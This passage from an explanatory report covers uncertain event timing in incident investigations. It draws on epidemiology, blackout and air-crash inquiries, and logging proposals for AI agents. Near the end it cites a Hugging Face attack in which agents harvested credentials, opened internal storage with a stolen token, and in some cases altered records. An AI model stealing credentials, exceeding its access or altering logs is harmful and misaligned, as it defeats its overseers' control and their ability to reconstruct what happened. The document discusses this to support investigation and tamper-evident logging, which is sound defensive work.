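These calculations depend on how events are spread over the day. If a fault always occurs six hours after an update, the recorded dates are the same when the company always updates at 10:00 but one day apart when it always updates at 20:00. Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024) found in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases* that assuming an even spread caused little error with daily records in realistic outbreaks, but more when delays were short compared with the recording period. They consider even daily records a problem for influenza, which has an incubation period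 of one or two days. The problem is far greater when an agent fails minutes after an update.

The longest delays matter most when a developer is deciding how long to watch an update before trusting it. Reich, Lessler and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating incubation period distributions with coarse data*, compared the full doubly censored analysis with a simpler one that reduces the data first. Both estimated the median about equally well, but the full analysis estimated unusually short and long delays more reliably.

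### Incidents that nobody has reported yet

Incident databases contain only incidents that somebody has already reported. If an analyst studies a model three months after its release, any incident that takes longer than that to be reported will be missing. This is called right truncation, and the analyst doesn't know that the missing cases exist. In right censoring, by contrast, the analyst knows about the case, such as a customer whose agent hasn't failed yet.

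Ignoring right truncation makes delays look too short. Charniga and colleagues cite an analysis of COVID-19 in early 2020 that estimated an average incubation period of 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected estimate suggested that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, when 14 days were needed. To correct for this, an analyst divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability that a delay would be short enough to be observed by the cut-off date. The method from Reich and colleagues handles two uncertain dates but not right truncation, so recent data need a method that handles both.

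Unreported incidents can also make a new model look safer than the old one. Suppose people report 60% of incidents within a month. If a database lists 12 incidents from a month ago, the real number is probably closer to 20. *Nowcast-It*, a set of tools for tracking epidemics, makes this kind of correction with a method that actuaries developed for insurance claims.

The correction requires a good estimate of the reporting delay, which is hard to get when incidents are becoming more common. Suppose half of all incidents take one month to be reported and half take three, for an average of two months, and the number of incidents doubles every month. Four times as many incidents happened a month ago as three months ago, so 80% of this month's reports will have the shorter delay, and the average delay across all of this month's reports will be only 1.4 months. Charniga and colleagues recommend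 grouping incidents by when they happened, not when people reported them, and correcting for right truncation. Correcting for growth as well would usually adjust for the same bias twice.

Reporting delays can also change over time. In data from the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, Park and colleagues found that these changes were far larger than any error from censoring or truncation. Reports of AI incidents might speed up after a scandal draws journalists' attention to a company, and a correction based on delays from before the scandal would then be wrong.

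### Did an update raise the incident rate?

Suppose a database includes every incident but gives only the date of each. It lists 14 incidents in the 30 days before a model update, six on the day of the update, and 20 in the 30 days after it. Each of those six could have happened before or after the update.

If all six incidents dated the day of the update came before it, there were 20 incidents on each side and no increase. If all six came after it, there were 14 before and 26 after, an increase of about 86%. The ratio of incidents after the update to incidents before it is therefore between 1.0 and about 1.9, whatever time of day the six happened.

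The bounds account for uncertainty about order, but not for chance. Even if the update had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 26 would occur about 8% of the time. When the data leave several estimates possible, Turnbull suggests running a statistical test at the extremes and checking whether the conclusion is the same. Here neither extreme meets the usual 5% standard, so the conclusion is the same whatever the six unknown times were. With a few more incidents after the update, those times might change the conclusion.

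Knowing the hour of the update helps only if some of the incidents also have times. Suppose the update went out at 15:00, and the original reports put two of the six tied incidents in the morning and one at 17:30. That leaves three unknown, so there were between 16 and 19 incidents before the update and between 21 and 24 after it. The ratio is now between 1.1 and 1.5. An analyst can narrow the range this way without looking up times for the other 34 incidents.

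Two events with different local dates can still be tied if the dates come from different time zones. An update released at 17:00 on 5 January in California comes out at 10:00 on 6 January in Tokyo. An incident dated 6 January in Tokyo could therefore have happened up to ten hours before the update, although its date is later. The analyst should convert dates to ranges in a single time zone before deciding which incidents are tied.

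Counting everything on the day of an update as "after" assumes that the update came first, which is part of what the analysis needs to establish. Suppose an agent fails for six customers in the morning, and the company releases an emergency fix that afternoon. Counting the six failures as "after" makes the fix look like the cause of the problem that prompted it.

Leaving out the day of the update gives a ratio of 20 to 14, or about 1.4, but discards the day on which a fast-acting fault would appear. In this example, that day is too unusual to ignore because it had six incidents, while other days averaged less than one. The update may have caused a burst of failures or been made in response to one. Or the database's editors may have used the update's date for incidents they couldn't date precisely.

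A higher incident rate after the update wouldn't prove that the update caused it, even with exact times. If the update attracted many new users, incidents could rise without the agent becoming less reliable. Comparing incidents per task would be better than comparing them per day.

### When cause and effect change within one time bin

A before-and-after comparison works for a single update that reaches everyone, but some changes happen at different times for different agents, and for reasons that also affect the outcome. Suppose staff restrict an agent's permissions when its errors increase. Restricted agents may still have more incidents than others because their errors were already increasing. Analysts can adjust for each agent's earlier errors, but they usually divide time into bins first, and bins that are too wide create a new bias.

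Suppose an agent's errors and permissions are recorded only once an hour. Staff restrict the agent at 10:10, and its errors fall by 10:40, so the 11:00 reading shows a restricted agent with few errors. A standard analysis assumes that the errors in each reading came before the permissions decision in the same reading. It therefore adjusts for the low error rate as if it came before the restriction, although the restriction caused it, and this removes part of the restriction's benefit from the estimate.

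Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020), in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation*, measured this problem with simulated data. Each dataset had 1,000 people, 257 time points, and a treatment that, if started, never stopped. They tried to estimate the average outcome if nobody had received the treatment, and repeated the analysis with wider and wider bins until only the first and last time points remained.

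Researchers tested three methods for estimating a treatment's effect. One gives extra weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition, another predicts the outcome by working backwards through time, and the third combines the two. Wide time bins caused substantial bias in all three, even when nothing influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Adams and colleagues then varied how long the treatment took to have an effect. The bias of the method that works backwards stayed near zero when the bins were no wider than this delay and grew once they were wider. The combined method behaved very similarly.

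Very narrow bins made the estimates vary more from one dataset to another, especially with the weighting method, which multiplies together an estimated probability for every bin. Some bins were so narrow that nobody started treatment in them. Adams and colleagues therefore recommend the widest bins in which a change in treatment can't yet affect anything else measured in the same bin. Six-hour bins might work for an antibiotic that has no noticeable effect for six hours, but if an agent reacts to new permissions within seconds, even one-minute bins would be too wide.

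They also studied 9,523 hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. They compared giving antibiotics within an hour of admission with giving none for the first 13 hours, and counted failing organ systems after 73 hours. In a simple comparison, the two groups showed almost no difference. But the patients who received early antibiotics were more likely to die in hospital (17.0% against 14.8%), probably because doctors treated the sickest patients first. Once they adjusted for the patients' condition, all three methods estimated that waiting led to more organ failure.

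The results were largely the same with bins of one, three and six hours. This suggests that the wider bins added little error, but the comparison can't detect an error that all three widths share. If doctors' decisions and patients' conditions affected each other within the first hour, even the one-hour bins would be too wide.

### What a binned estimate measures

Binning can also make it unclear which treatment an estimate describes. If an agent's permissions were restricted at both 10:00 and 11:00, staff may have kept the restriction for the whole hour or lifted it for 50 minutes in between. The two histories look identical in hourly data but could lead to very different numbers of incidents. Sun and Crawford (2023) point out in *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment* that the effect of being "restricted at 10:00 and 11:00" then has no single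 meaning.

Identification bias is the difference between what a method would estimate with unlimited subjects and the true effect, so adding subjects can't reduce it. Adding time points removes the part of the bias that comes from binning, but not the part from a poor adjustment method. In one study's linear model, a standard method called the g-formula approached the true effect as the number of time points grew, but a simpler adjustment that used only the last outcome before the end did not.

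The g-formula also had no identification bias in this model when the treatment had no effect, so binning alone would not have created a false effect. It could still make a real effect look larger or smaller. These results may not hold for agents, whose behaviour can change abruptly.

Sun and Crawford suggest repeating an analysis with half the time points to see how much the estimate changes. If the confidence interval excludes zero, their sensitivity measure is

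ζ = (distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval) / (change in the estimate with half the time points).

Suppose restricting permissions prevents an estimated 5 incidents per 100 runs, with a confidence interval from 3 to 7. If the estimate falls to 4 with half the time points, ζ is 3. If it falls to 1, ζ is only 0.75, and binning could plausibly explain the result. But a high ζ doesn't prove that the bins are narrow enough. If an agent reacts in two seconds, one-minute and two-minute readings may give similar estimates because both miss the reaction.

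### Working event by event

Some newer methods avoid dividing time into bins. *Sequential Regressions for Continuous-Time Causal Inference with Treatment-Assigned-at-Visit Interventions* (Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues, 2026) describes one that groups patients by the number of events they have had, such as doctor's visits, instead of by calendar time. The method starts with the last event and works backwards. At each step, it uses a patient's history, including the times of earlier events, to predict the risk under the treatment plan.

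They tested it on simulated diabetes patients, estimating the risk of a serious heart problem within a year if everyone stayed on a drug. They compared it with a standard method that used two six-month bins and recorded each patient's treatment at the start of each bin. The standard method therefore counted patients who stopped taking the drug partway through the second bin as still on it. When the drug worked, these patients made staying on it look riskier than it was. The event-by-event method had almost no bias in any of these tests. The binned method also did well when visits were regular and lined up with the bins.

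Two bins a year is very coarse, so the comparison is better evidence that binning can do harm than of how often it does. With only 200 patients, the new method was less reliable and its confidence intervals were too narrow.

The approach should suit agent transcripts, which are already sequences of events. An analyst could treat each tool call as an event and study the effect of restricting permissions before the next one. But the method also needs the time of each event, so analysts would have to adapt it for transcripts that give only the order. It also can't handle two events with the same timestamp whose order is unknown, because it requires knowing, for example, whether an agent's errors rose before or after staff restricted it.

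### Bounds, a model or finer data

In the example with 40 incidents, the bounds on the ratio were 1.0 and 1.9. An analyst who wants a single estimate can add a model of when incidents happen during the day. If the update went out at 15:00 and the incident rate was constant before it and constant after it, the best estimate of the ratio is about 1.3. If incidents happen only between 09:00 and 17:00, more of the six probably came before the update, and the estimate falls to about 1.2.

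The choice between these two models matters little here, but both assume that the update happened on an ordinary day, which the six incidents make hard to believe. Both estimates are too low if the update caused a burst of failures that evening, and too high if the failures prompted the update. Models are more useful for estimating typical delays across hundreds of incidents, where one unusual day has little influence.

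Finer data are usually best if they exist, and an analyst may need them for only a few events. Finding the times of six incidents would take much less work than modeling the day convincingly. If nobody recorded those times, it is safer to report the bounds along with any model estimate, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on its assumptions.

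## How accident investigators handle uncertain timing, and what they require to be recorded

Investigators of blackouts and crashes often have timestamps precise to a fraction of a second but still can't always tell which event came first. Recorders' clocks differ, some equipment keeps no usable record, and hundreds of events can occur within a minute. Investigators have found ways to reconstruct the sequence anyway. Some industries now have rules for clock accuracy and what equipment must record, but AI developers face few comparable rules.

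### Aligning recorders after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. The lack of synchronised recorders made it very difficult to reconstruct the sequence of events, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that investigators took event times from the timestamp on each data record, usually to the nearest second and sometimes to a fraction of a second. Thousands of these events involved transmission lines alone.

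Some clocks had never been set to the national time standard, and some computers became overloaded during the blackout and stamped events late. A clock that is 75 seconds fast is easy to correct, because every entry is wrong by the same amount. An overloaded computer may stamp one event two seconds late and another a minute late, so no single correction works. The investigators therefore established which events had accurate times and used those to check the rest.

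Investigators can align two recorders if both registered the same event, such as the failure of a large power line, which disturbs the voltage over a wide area almost at once. Suppose a recorder with an accurate clock logs a line failure at 16:05:57, and a second recorder logs the same disturbance at 16:07:12. The second clock is about 75 seconds fast, so an event it stamped 16:06:30 happened at about 16:05:15. But if both recorders drop fractions of a second, the offset could be anywhere from 74 to 76 seconds, and the event happened between 16:05:14 and 16:05:17. Aligning the recorders therefore widens the interval for the event from one second to three. If investigators can connect two recorders only through a third, the extra step adds another two seconds.

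A second shared event, preferably about an hour from the first, will show whether the offset between the clocks changed. A shared event works much like a time anchor in an agent transcript, except that neither clock has to be right if investigators only want the order of events.

### Which times mattered in 2003

One finding about the 2003 blackout depended on the order of two computer failures. At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, the software that warned operators about problems stopped working at 14:14. A second control-room server failed at 14:54. Support staff could see that everything on the server had stopped, but didn't realise that the alarms had stopped 40 minutes earlier. An investigator who knew only when the server failed could easily have blamed it for the loss of the alarms. Because the alarms stopped first, the server can't have been the cause, and NERC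 concluded that the alarm software had failed independently.

Operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the alarms had failed, although scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time. If an AI agent's log suddenly goes quiet, that is also worth recording in the timeline.

Starting at 15:05, three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees. NERC thought it extremely unlikely that three properly cleared lines would fail by chance within 30 minutes in calm weather, and it traced all three failures to FirstEnergy's neglect of the trees. The close timing was useful evidence of a common cause only because such failures are normally rare.

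NERC concluded that after the Sammis-Star line failed at 16:05:57, the equipment installed at the time could hardly have stopped the failures from spreading. NERC therefore looked for the causes of the blackout in the events before that moment. This made the investigation much easier, because the order of the hundreds of later events couldn't change the explanation of how the blackout began.

The explanation of how far the blackout spread could still change. In Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*, the transmission expert Jack Casazza said that if certain protective relays had not disconnected, the Midwest might have kept its power, or the whole East Coast might have lost it. The official report cautioned that nobody might ever completely prove a theory about these events, because simulating them was so complex. Some utilities had also sent incomplete data or had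 not fully answered questions about when and why their equipment shut down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published a detailed timeline of the August 2003 blackout that September, seven months before its final report. It cautioned that the timeline did not explain why the blackout occurred or assign fault, as IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls* (2003) noted. Publishing the sequence first gives other people a chance to correct it before anyone has built a theory on it. The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) then recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised data recorders at facilities whose records a future investigation might need.

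### Millisecond times in the Iberian blackout

Timing remained a problem even after clocks improved. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after generators disconnected one after another. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by people from two unaffected operators. The panel published the sequence of events first and the causes later, as the 2003 task force had done (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

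The sequence, as Modern Power Systems (2025) summarised it, mixes exact times with ranges:

| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar generators totalling 208 megawatts disconnect |
| Milliseconds after 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16.460 | Solar plants at one substation in Badajoz disconnect |
| 12:33:16.820 | Solar plants at another substation in Badajoz disconnect |
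| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18.020 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, totalling about 930 megawatts |
| 12:33:21.535 | The ordinary (AC) lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:23.960 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The ranges are useful because they show where the panel couldn't separate events, which a table of exact times would have hidden.

Many of the plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. When they disconnected, the voltage rose. But plants also disconnect to protect themselves from high voltage, so a high reading recorded around the time of a disconnection could be its cause or its effect.

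At 12:33:16.460 the recorded voltage was 435.4 kilovolts, just above Spain's upper limit of 435. The panel cautioned that this reading might already reflect the loss of the plants, because of how the measuring devices calculate and timestamp their values. The devices calculate each reading from a short stretch of the signal. If that stretch is 100 milliseconds long and the device stamps the reading with the time of the stretch's midpoint, a reading stamped at the moment of disconnection includes 50 milliseconds of voltage from after the disconnection. To find the voltage that the plants reacted to, an investigator needs the last reading whose stretch ended before the plants disconnected.

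The difference matters for blame because, if the voltage was below 435 kilovolts until the plants disconnected, they may have left the grid while conditions were still within the permitted range. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that many protection settings differed from the rules or from what the system needed. It also matters where the voltage was measured. When the Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on its 220-kilovolt side, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was only 417.9 kilovolts.

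An agent's hourly error rate can mislead in the same way if staff restricted its permissions partway through the hour.

### Physical evidence of missing events

A grid's frequency drops when it loses generation, so investigators can use the size of the drop to check whether their list of disconnections is complete. In the last group in the table, the plants they could identify had been producing about 930 megawatts. The frequency drop suggested a loss of more than 1,100 megawatts, so at least 170 megawatts of disconnections were probably missing from the sequence.

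The final report said many events happened too close together for the panel to establish their exact order, because not all the data were synchronised accurately enough. It also said some disconnections might be missing from its table, according to the passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Several plant owners said they had no recordings of the fault, so the panel could not work out why their plants had disconnected, and timestamps accurate to the millisecond would have helped little.

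The panel found several interacting causes, and more precise times wouldn't have narrowed them to one. The causes included a feedback loop in which rising voltage disconnected generators, and each disconnection raised the voltage further, leading to more disconnections.

Official accounts give different times for the collapse of the Spanish system. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator REE, puts it at 12:33:24. A Spanish government committee, the Comité de análisis 28A, put zero voltage at 12:33:30. Both could be right, because REE's time matches the loss of the last link to France and the voltage may have taken another six seconds to reach zero. Investigators should check whether two times refer to the same event before treating the difference as clock error.

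### One second between two switches

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported a month later that the two engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" one after another "with a time gap of 1 second", as quoted by the broadcaster DW.

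Flight recorders check many on-off signals at regular intervals, and the preliminary report did not give the interval for these switches. If the recorder checked both at the same instant once a second, a rate that US rules allow for many such signals, then one switch moved during one second and the other during the next. The order would be certain, but the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds.

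If the recorder checked the switches at different points in each second, even the order in which they moved could be uncertain. Suppose it first found switch 1 off at 42.9 seconds and switch 2 off at 43.1. Dropping the fractions gives a gap of one second. But switch 1 could have moved between 41.9 and 42.9 seconds, and switch 2 between 42.1 and 43.1, so either may have moved first. The sampling rate also matters when inferring the cause, because a single fault that affected both switches would fit a gap close to zero better than a gap of two seconds.

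One-second resolution is enough for other questions. The Financial Times' *Fuel to Air India 171's engines was cut off* reports that the switches returned to "run" between 10 and 14 seconds later, by which time the engines had lost thrust. Sampling error could not plausibly reverse the order of those two events.

The main dispute is about what happened before the switches moved. Some critics of the official account have suggested that an electrical fault came first. The engines drive the plane's main generators, so cutting off the fuel would also be expected to cause a loss of power. Evidence of a power failure would therefore support the critics only if the power failed before the cutoff.

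The cockpit voice recording could help. According to the preliminary report, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The published account doesn't give the time of this exchange. The aviation expert Sanjay Lazar told DW it was regrettable that the full transcript was not public. Many airliners record sound and flight data on separate devices, so US rules require the data recorder to log either when a pilot transmits by radio or another synchronising signal. The voice recorder also picks up the radio transmission, so investigators can use it to align the two recordings.

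Investigators also looked for physical evidence about the switches. The US aviation regulator had warned in 2018 that the locking feature on such switches could disengage, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections (Fortune, 2025). But India's government told Parliament on 30 July 2026 that the switches showed no defect, according to MiGFlug's *Air India’s Fuel Switch Passed Every Test* (2026), a post on an aviation company's blog. This makes a mechanical failure less likely but doesn't show who moved the switches or why.

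MiGFlug's *Air India 171* (2026) reports that the bureau issued an interim update on the first anniversary of the crash and was expected to finish its report later in 2026. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* reports that analysis of the engines was still under way in June. Until there is decisive evidence, investigators can keep considering the rival sequences and list what each one predicts. For example, if an electrical fault came first, some other equipment should have recorded a disturbance before the switches moved.

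### A precise sequence without an agreed cause

Investigators sometimes know the order of events almost perfectly and still disagree about the cause. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

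The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds its software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her movement history, which made it harder to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

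The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety assessments and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's weak oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

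Someone else could use the same sequence to argue that the software was the main cause. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17. By the but-for test, the operator's distraction, the pause and the disabled brakes may all have been causes. More precise timestamps would not help choose among them, because the disagreement is about what each party should have done.

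### The conditions behind the events

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that describing accidents as chains of events leads investigators to overlook the conditions that made the accidents possible. She also points out that the choice of first event is largely arbitrary, because an investigator can nearly always add an earlier one. A sequence that starts 5.6 seconds before an impact will usually include the operator's last action, but it can't include a company's decision, months earlier, to switch off the emergency brakes.

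The official accounts of the Iberian blackout start at very different times. The panel's detailed sequence began at 12:32 on the day of the blackout. REE found nothing significant before noon and began its main account at noon. The government committee went back six days, to voltage problems on 22 April. The choice of starting time also affects who appears responsible, as Strategic Energy noted when it compared the two Spanish reports.

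REE's own report contains some reasons to start the sequence earlier. Two railway transformers disconnected between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, which REE called a possible prelude to later events elsewhere. REE also found that small swings at 0.6 hertz, the same frequency as the large ones after noon, had been occurring since 10:30. The committee adds that one of the ten power stations scheduled to help control the voltage, in the south-west, had broken down and was declared unavailable at 19:47 the previous evening. A sequence that begins at noon can't include that breakdown as an event, although the capacity to control the voltage was still reduced when the voltage began to rise.

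NERC took a similar view to Leveson's in 2004, writing that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". It looked for causes in the decisions and omissions of organisations, such as FirstEnergy's failure to cut back trees or to install anything that would detect dead alarms. Each cause had to meet three conditions:

- It existed before the blackout.
- Without it, the blackout would not have happened.
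- Together with the other causes, it was enough to produce the blackout.

Poor communication in FirstEnergy's control room added to the confusion, but it did not meet this test because NERC judged that better communication would not have prevented the blackout. Such judgements depend on what people would have done in other circumstances, so they are more debatable than the times of events.

The test also covers only the blackout that happened. NERC warned that cutting the trees might not have prevented a different failure that afternoon, because the Cleveland area was already at greater risk of voltage collapse if a particular nuclear plant shut down.

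Investigators still need the sequence of events, despite the criticism of event chains. It is best used to test an explanation, whatever kind of cause that explanation proposes. NERC's first condition is about timing, and an explanation that blames the dead alarms would be wrong if the alarms had still been working when the lines failed. Leveson's own accident analysis method, CAST, includes establishing the events that led directly to the loss.

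An AI incident timeline can include conditions by giving each a start and an end. For example, "The test environment had an open route to the internet" belongs on the timeline for the whole period when it was true, even if no agent used the route for hours. An investigator can then see which conditions held when each event happened, without having to assign a condition to a single minute.

### Rules for clocks and the order of events

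UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars, has one of the clearest rules for events with the same timestamp. A car must record when its driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, among other events. Times are in whole seconds and must be accurate to within one second. If several events share a timestamp, the record must still show the order in which they happened.

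That rule preserves the order of events within one car, but when two cars crash into each other, each has its own clock. By the formula for events on different clocks, an investigator can prove which event came first only if their timestamps differ by at least three seconds. More than half of the Tempe sequence fits within three seconds.

Other industries need much closer agreement. Europe's trading rules required high-frequency traders from 2018 to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC and record times to the microsecond. NERC requires fault and event recorders at important points on the grid to stay within two milliseconds of UTC. The table shows how far apart two recorders' timestamps have to be to establish an order if both only just comply:

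| Rule | Largest clock error | Gap that proves the order |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| NERC recorder standard | 2 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds, plus the resolution |
| EU rules for high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 201 microseconds |
| EU AI Act | No limit stated | Can't be calculated |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide and use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must include the start and end time of each use. But the Act has no requirements for timestamp resolution, clock accuracy, or how to handle events that share a timestamp. A company could therefore comply with logs that don't show whether a credential theft came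 before a storage access.

The logging duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Technical standards could fill in some of the missing details. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, sets out common requirements and a shared format for recording events. The shared format makes it easier to merge logs from different companies, but investigators would still need to know the error of each clock.

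### Records that would help with agents

AI agents pass work to one another, which creates a problem that cars and power stations mostly don't have. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that an ordinary trace can record every call and still not show which actions belonged to a particular delegation. Suppose two users ask an agent for help in the same minute. It passes both jobs to a second agent, which then deletes a file. The log shows both requests and the deletion, but not which request led to the deletion.

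Sharma and Shah propose that each action carry an identifier for the delegation, a link to the action that started it and a reference to the original goal. With those, an investigator could trace the deletion back to one of the users even if every timestamp were missing. The record would also show what each agent had permission to do, and an agent could not delegate more authority than it had. Even without knowing the exact order of events, an investigator could then see that an agent had exceeded its authority. The proposal is a draft architecture with no test results, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a real incident.

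Logs with parent links still need sequence numbers. If one planning step starts two tool calls, both have the same parent, and the link can't show which call ran first. An agent could number its actions as it takes them, and the numbers would still show the order if somebody later sorted or merged the logs. An investigator who finds actions 41, 42 and 44 would also know to look for 43. Each number needs a run identifier, because a container that resets may start counting from 1 again. To record order between agents, the software would have to log the messages they exchange or keep vector clocks.

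Agents could also store times as intervals, as Google's Spanner database has done since at least 2012. Its clock service, TrueTime, returns the earliest and latest times it could be, usually a few milliseconds apart, and the database waits until the uncertainty has passed before it finalises a change. An agent could save both limits without waiting, and an investigator could later check whether the intervals overlap. A tool call can last several minutes, so it would need one pair of limits for its start and another for its finish.

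In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue that public incident reports usually lack sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. They recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. Information about tools can also settle questions of timing, such as whether a tool timestamps its results when it starts or when it finishes.

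### Storage, privacy and trust

Ordering data takes little space. If a sequence number, a parent link and two time limits together take 100 bytes, a million actions need about 100 megabytes. The text of the agents' reasoning and tool results can take far more. Developers could therefore keep the ordering data for every action for years and delete most of the text sooner, except around security events. NERC could tell only afterwards that the minutes before 16:05:57 mattered most, so it makes sense to record ordering data everywhere.

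Deleting the text protects privacy only partly, because a list of when somebody's agent sent messages and opened medical records could still reveal a lot about that person. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold records. Of 67 organisations that the Spanish committee consulted about publishing their information, one gave permission and 57 gave no express authorisation. The committee wrote that confidentiality had sometimes made it harder to get evidence for cross-checking. Giving investigators access under strict conditions, without publishing everything, seems a reasonable compromise. But other experts then can't check the sequence of events, which is the complaint about the Air India transcript.

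Records are also less useful if the people or agents under investigation can change them, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case. To make changes detectable, the logging software can give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing or removing an entry then makes every later hash incorrect. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the software should regularly send the latest one to a separate organisation.

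A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the clock was right. It also can't recover events that nobody recorded, which was the main problem with the Spanish plants that had no fault recordings. For agents, it would probably help most to have reliable records of a few kinds of action, such as using a credential, changing a permission, messaging another agent or altering an outside system.

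### A model timeline entry

The storage access at 17:06 during the Hugging Face attack shows what a useful entry could contain. The interval below assumes the clock was within five seconds of UTC.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Agents opened an internal Hugging Face storage area with a harvested token |
| Recorded time | 17:06 UTC, 12 July 2026 |
| Interval | 17:05:55 to 17:07:05 |
| Source | OpenAI's table of key events, August 2026 |
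| Known order | After the credential harvest at 16:18, because the timestamps are 48 minutes apart |
| Unknown order | Before, during or after the credential theft also recorded at 17:06 |
| Evidence that could settle the cause | A storage log showing which token the agents used, matched to what each theft yielded |

If the storage log turns up later, the investigator should add what it shows and keep the earlier version of the entry, so readers can see which conclusions changed.
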